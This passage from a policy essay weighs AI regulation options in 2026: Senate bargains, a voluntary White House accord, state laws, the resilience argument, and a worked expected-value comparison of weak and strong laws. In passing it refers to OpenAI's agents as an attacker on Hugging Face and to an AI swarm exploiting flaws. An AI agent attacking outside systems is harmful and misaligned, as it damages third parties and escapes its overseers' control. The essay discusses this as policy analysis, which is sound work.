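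Safety advocates could not judge the bargain without seeing the text. A power to block releases would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, and a broad override of state laws might have stopped California from filling that gap. A duty of care might have helped if it covered a company's internal conduct. Maria Cantwell's proposed tests by national laboratories could have complemented the power to block releases by giving officials the evidence they would need to defend their orders in court.

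On 29 September, with the Senate talks stalled, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

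The accord leaves state powers intact, and its deadlines come sooner than those in any of the bills, but nobody can fine a company that misses them. Casar has objected that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", and his objection applies to the accord. California might be able to enforce some of the accord's promises, because SB 53 would bind a company to those it wrote into its published safety framework.

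The accord also gives little indication of whether Trump would sign a binding law. Roll Call reported that a week before the signing, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race that the United States was winning. State politicians were moving faster. According to Fortune, Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan.

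### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate much AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones, and they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

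Resilience has an advantage over every proposal to slow frontier AI development, because it also helps against open-weight models, foreign models and models whose developers ignore the law. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or OpenAI's agents. Governments can also fund resilience without first agreeing on the probability of human extinction.

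Resilience would be less reassuring against the swarm that Amodei fears, which might find and exploit flaws faster than thousands of separate organisations can repair them. Kapoor and his colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, but that may also make them slow to defend themselves. Their argument best supports moderate laws that make institutions learn, as incident reporting can. It does not show that resilience alone would be enough if AI research accelerates sharply.

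### If there is less time

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts depend partly on how much AI is already speeding up research, which is hard for outsiders to measure, but METR's findings at Anthropic make the forecasts harder to dismiss.

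A shorter forecast weakens the stepping-stone argument, because officials who begin collecting incident reports in 2027 may not have time to learn from them, persuade a legislature and enforce a stricter law. A shorter forecast also weakens the case for holding out. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, so a strong law before then needs either his signature or two-thirds of both houses of Congress. If advocates wait for a more sympathetic president, the danger may arrive first.

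Which argument is weakened more depends on how soon the weak law would start to work. In the earlier invented example, the weak law reduces risk by 1 percentage point and the strong one by 10. Suppose there is plenty of time, and the strong law has a 20% chance of passing if advocates hold out and a 12% chance if they accept the weak law first. Holding out then reduces risk by an expected 2 points, and accepting reduces it by 1 + 9 × 0.12, or about 2.1, so the two options are nearly equal.

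Now suppose that dangerous systems will arrive soon and that both chances fall to a quarter of what they were, to 5% if advocates hold out and 3% if they accept the weak law. Holding out is then worth 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 points. If the weak law protects people at once, accepting it is worth 1 + 9 × 0.03, or about 1.3 points, more than twice as much. But if its duties begin only after the dangerous systems arrive, the weak law is worth nothing by itself, and accepting it is worth 10 × 0.03, or 0.3 points, less than holding out.

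Starting dates therefore matter to advocates who expect powerful AI soon. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would not require any company to have a federal framework before then either. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, AI might overtake the best human researchers before those duties begin. A six-page law that requires companies to monitor their internal agents within a month could be more useful than a comprehensive law that starts in two years.

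The example assumes that less time means a proportionally smaller chance of a strong law, and the events of autumn 2026 are some evidence against that. Eighteen months after the House voted for a moratorium on state AI laws, the head of a leading AI company was asking for the government to have the power to stop his own training runs. If visible danger moves politicians that quickly, a strong law could become possible within months of the next accident. Whether or not they had accepted a weaker law, advocates would then need a bill drafted and officials able to enforce it.
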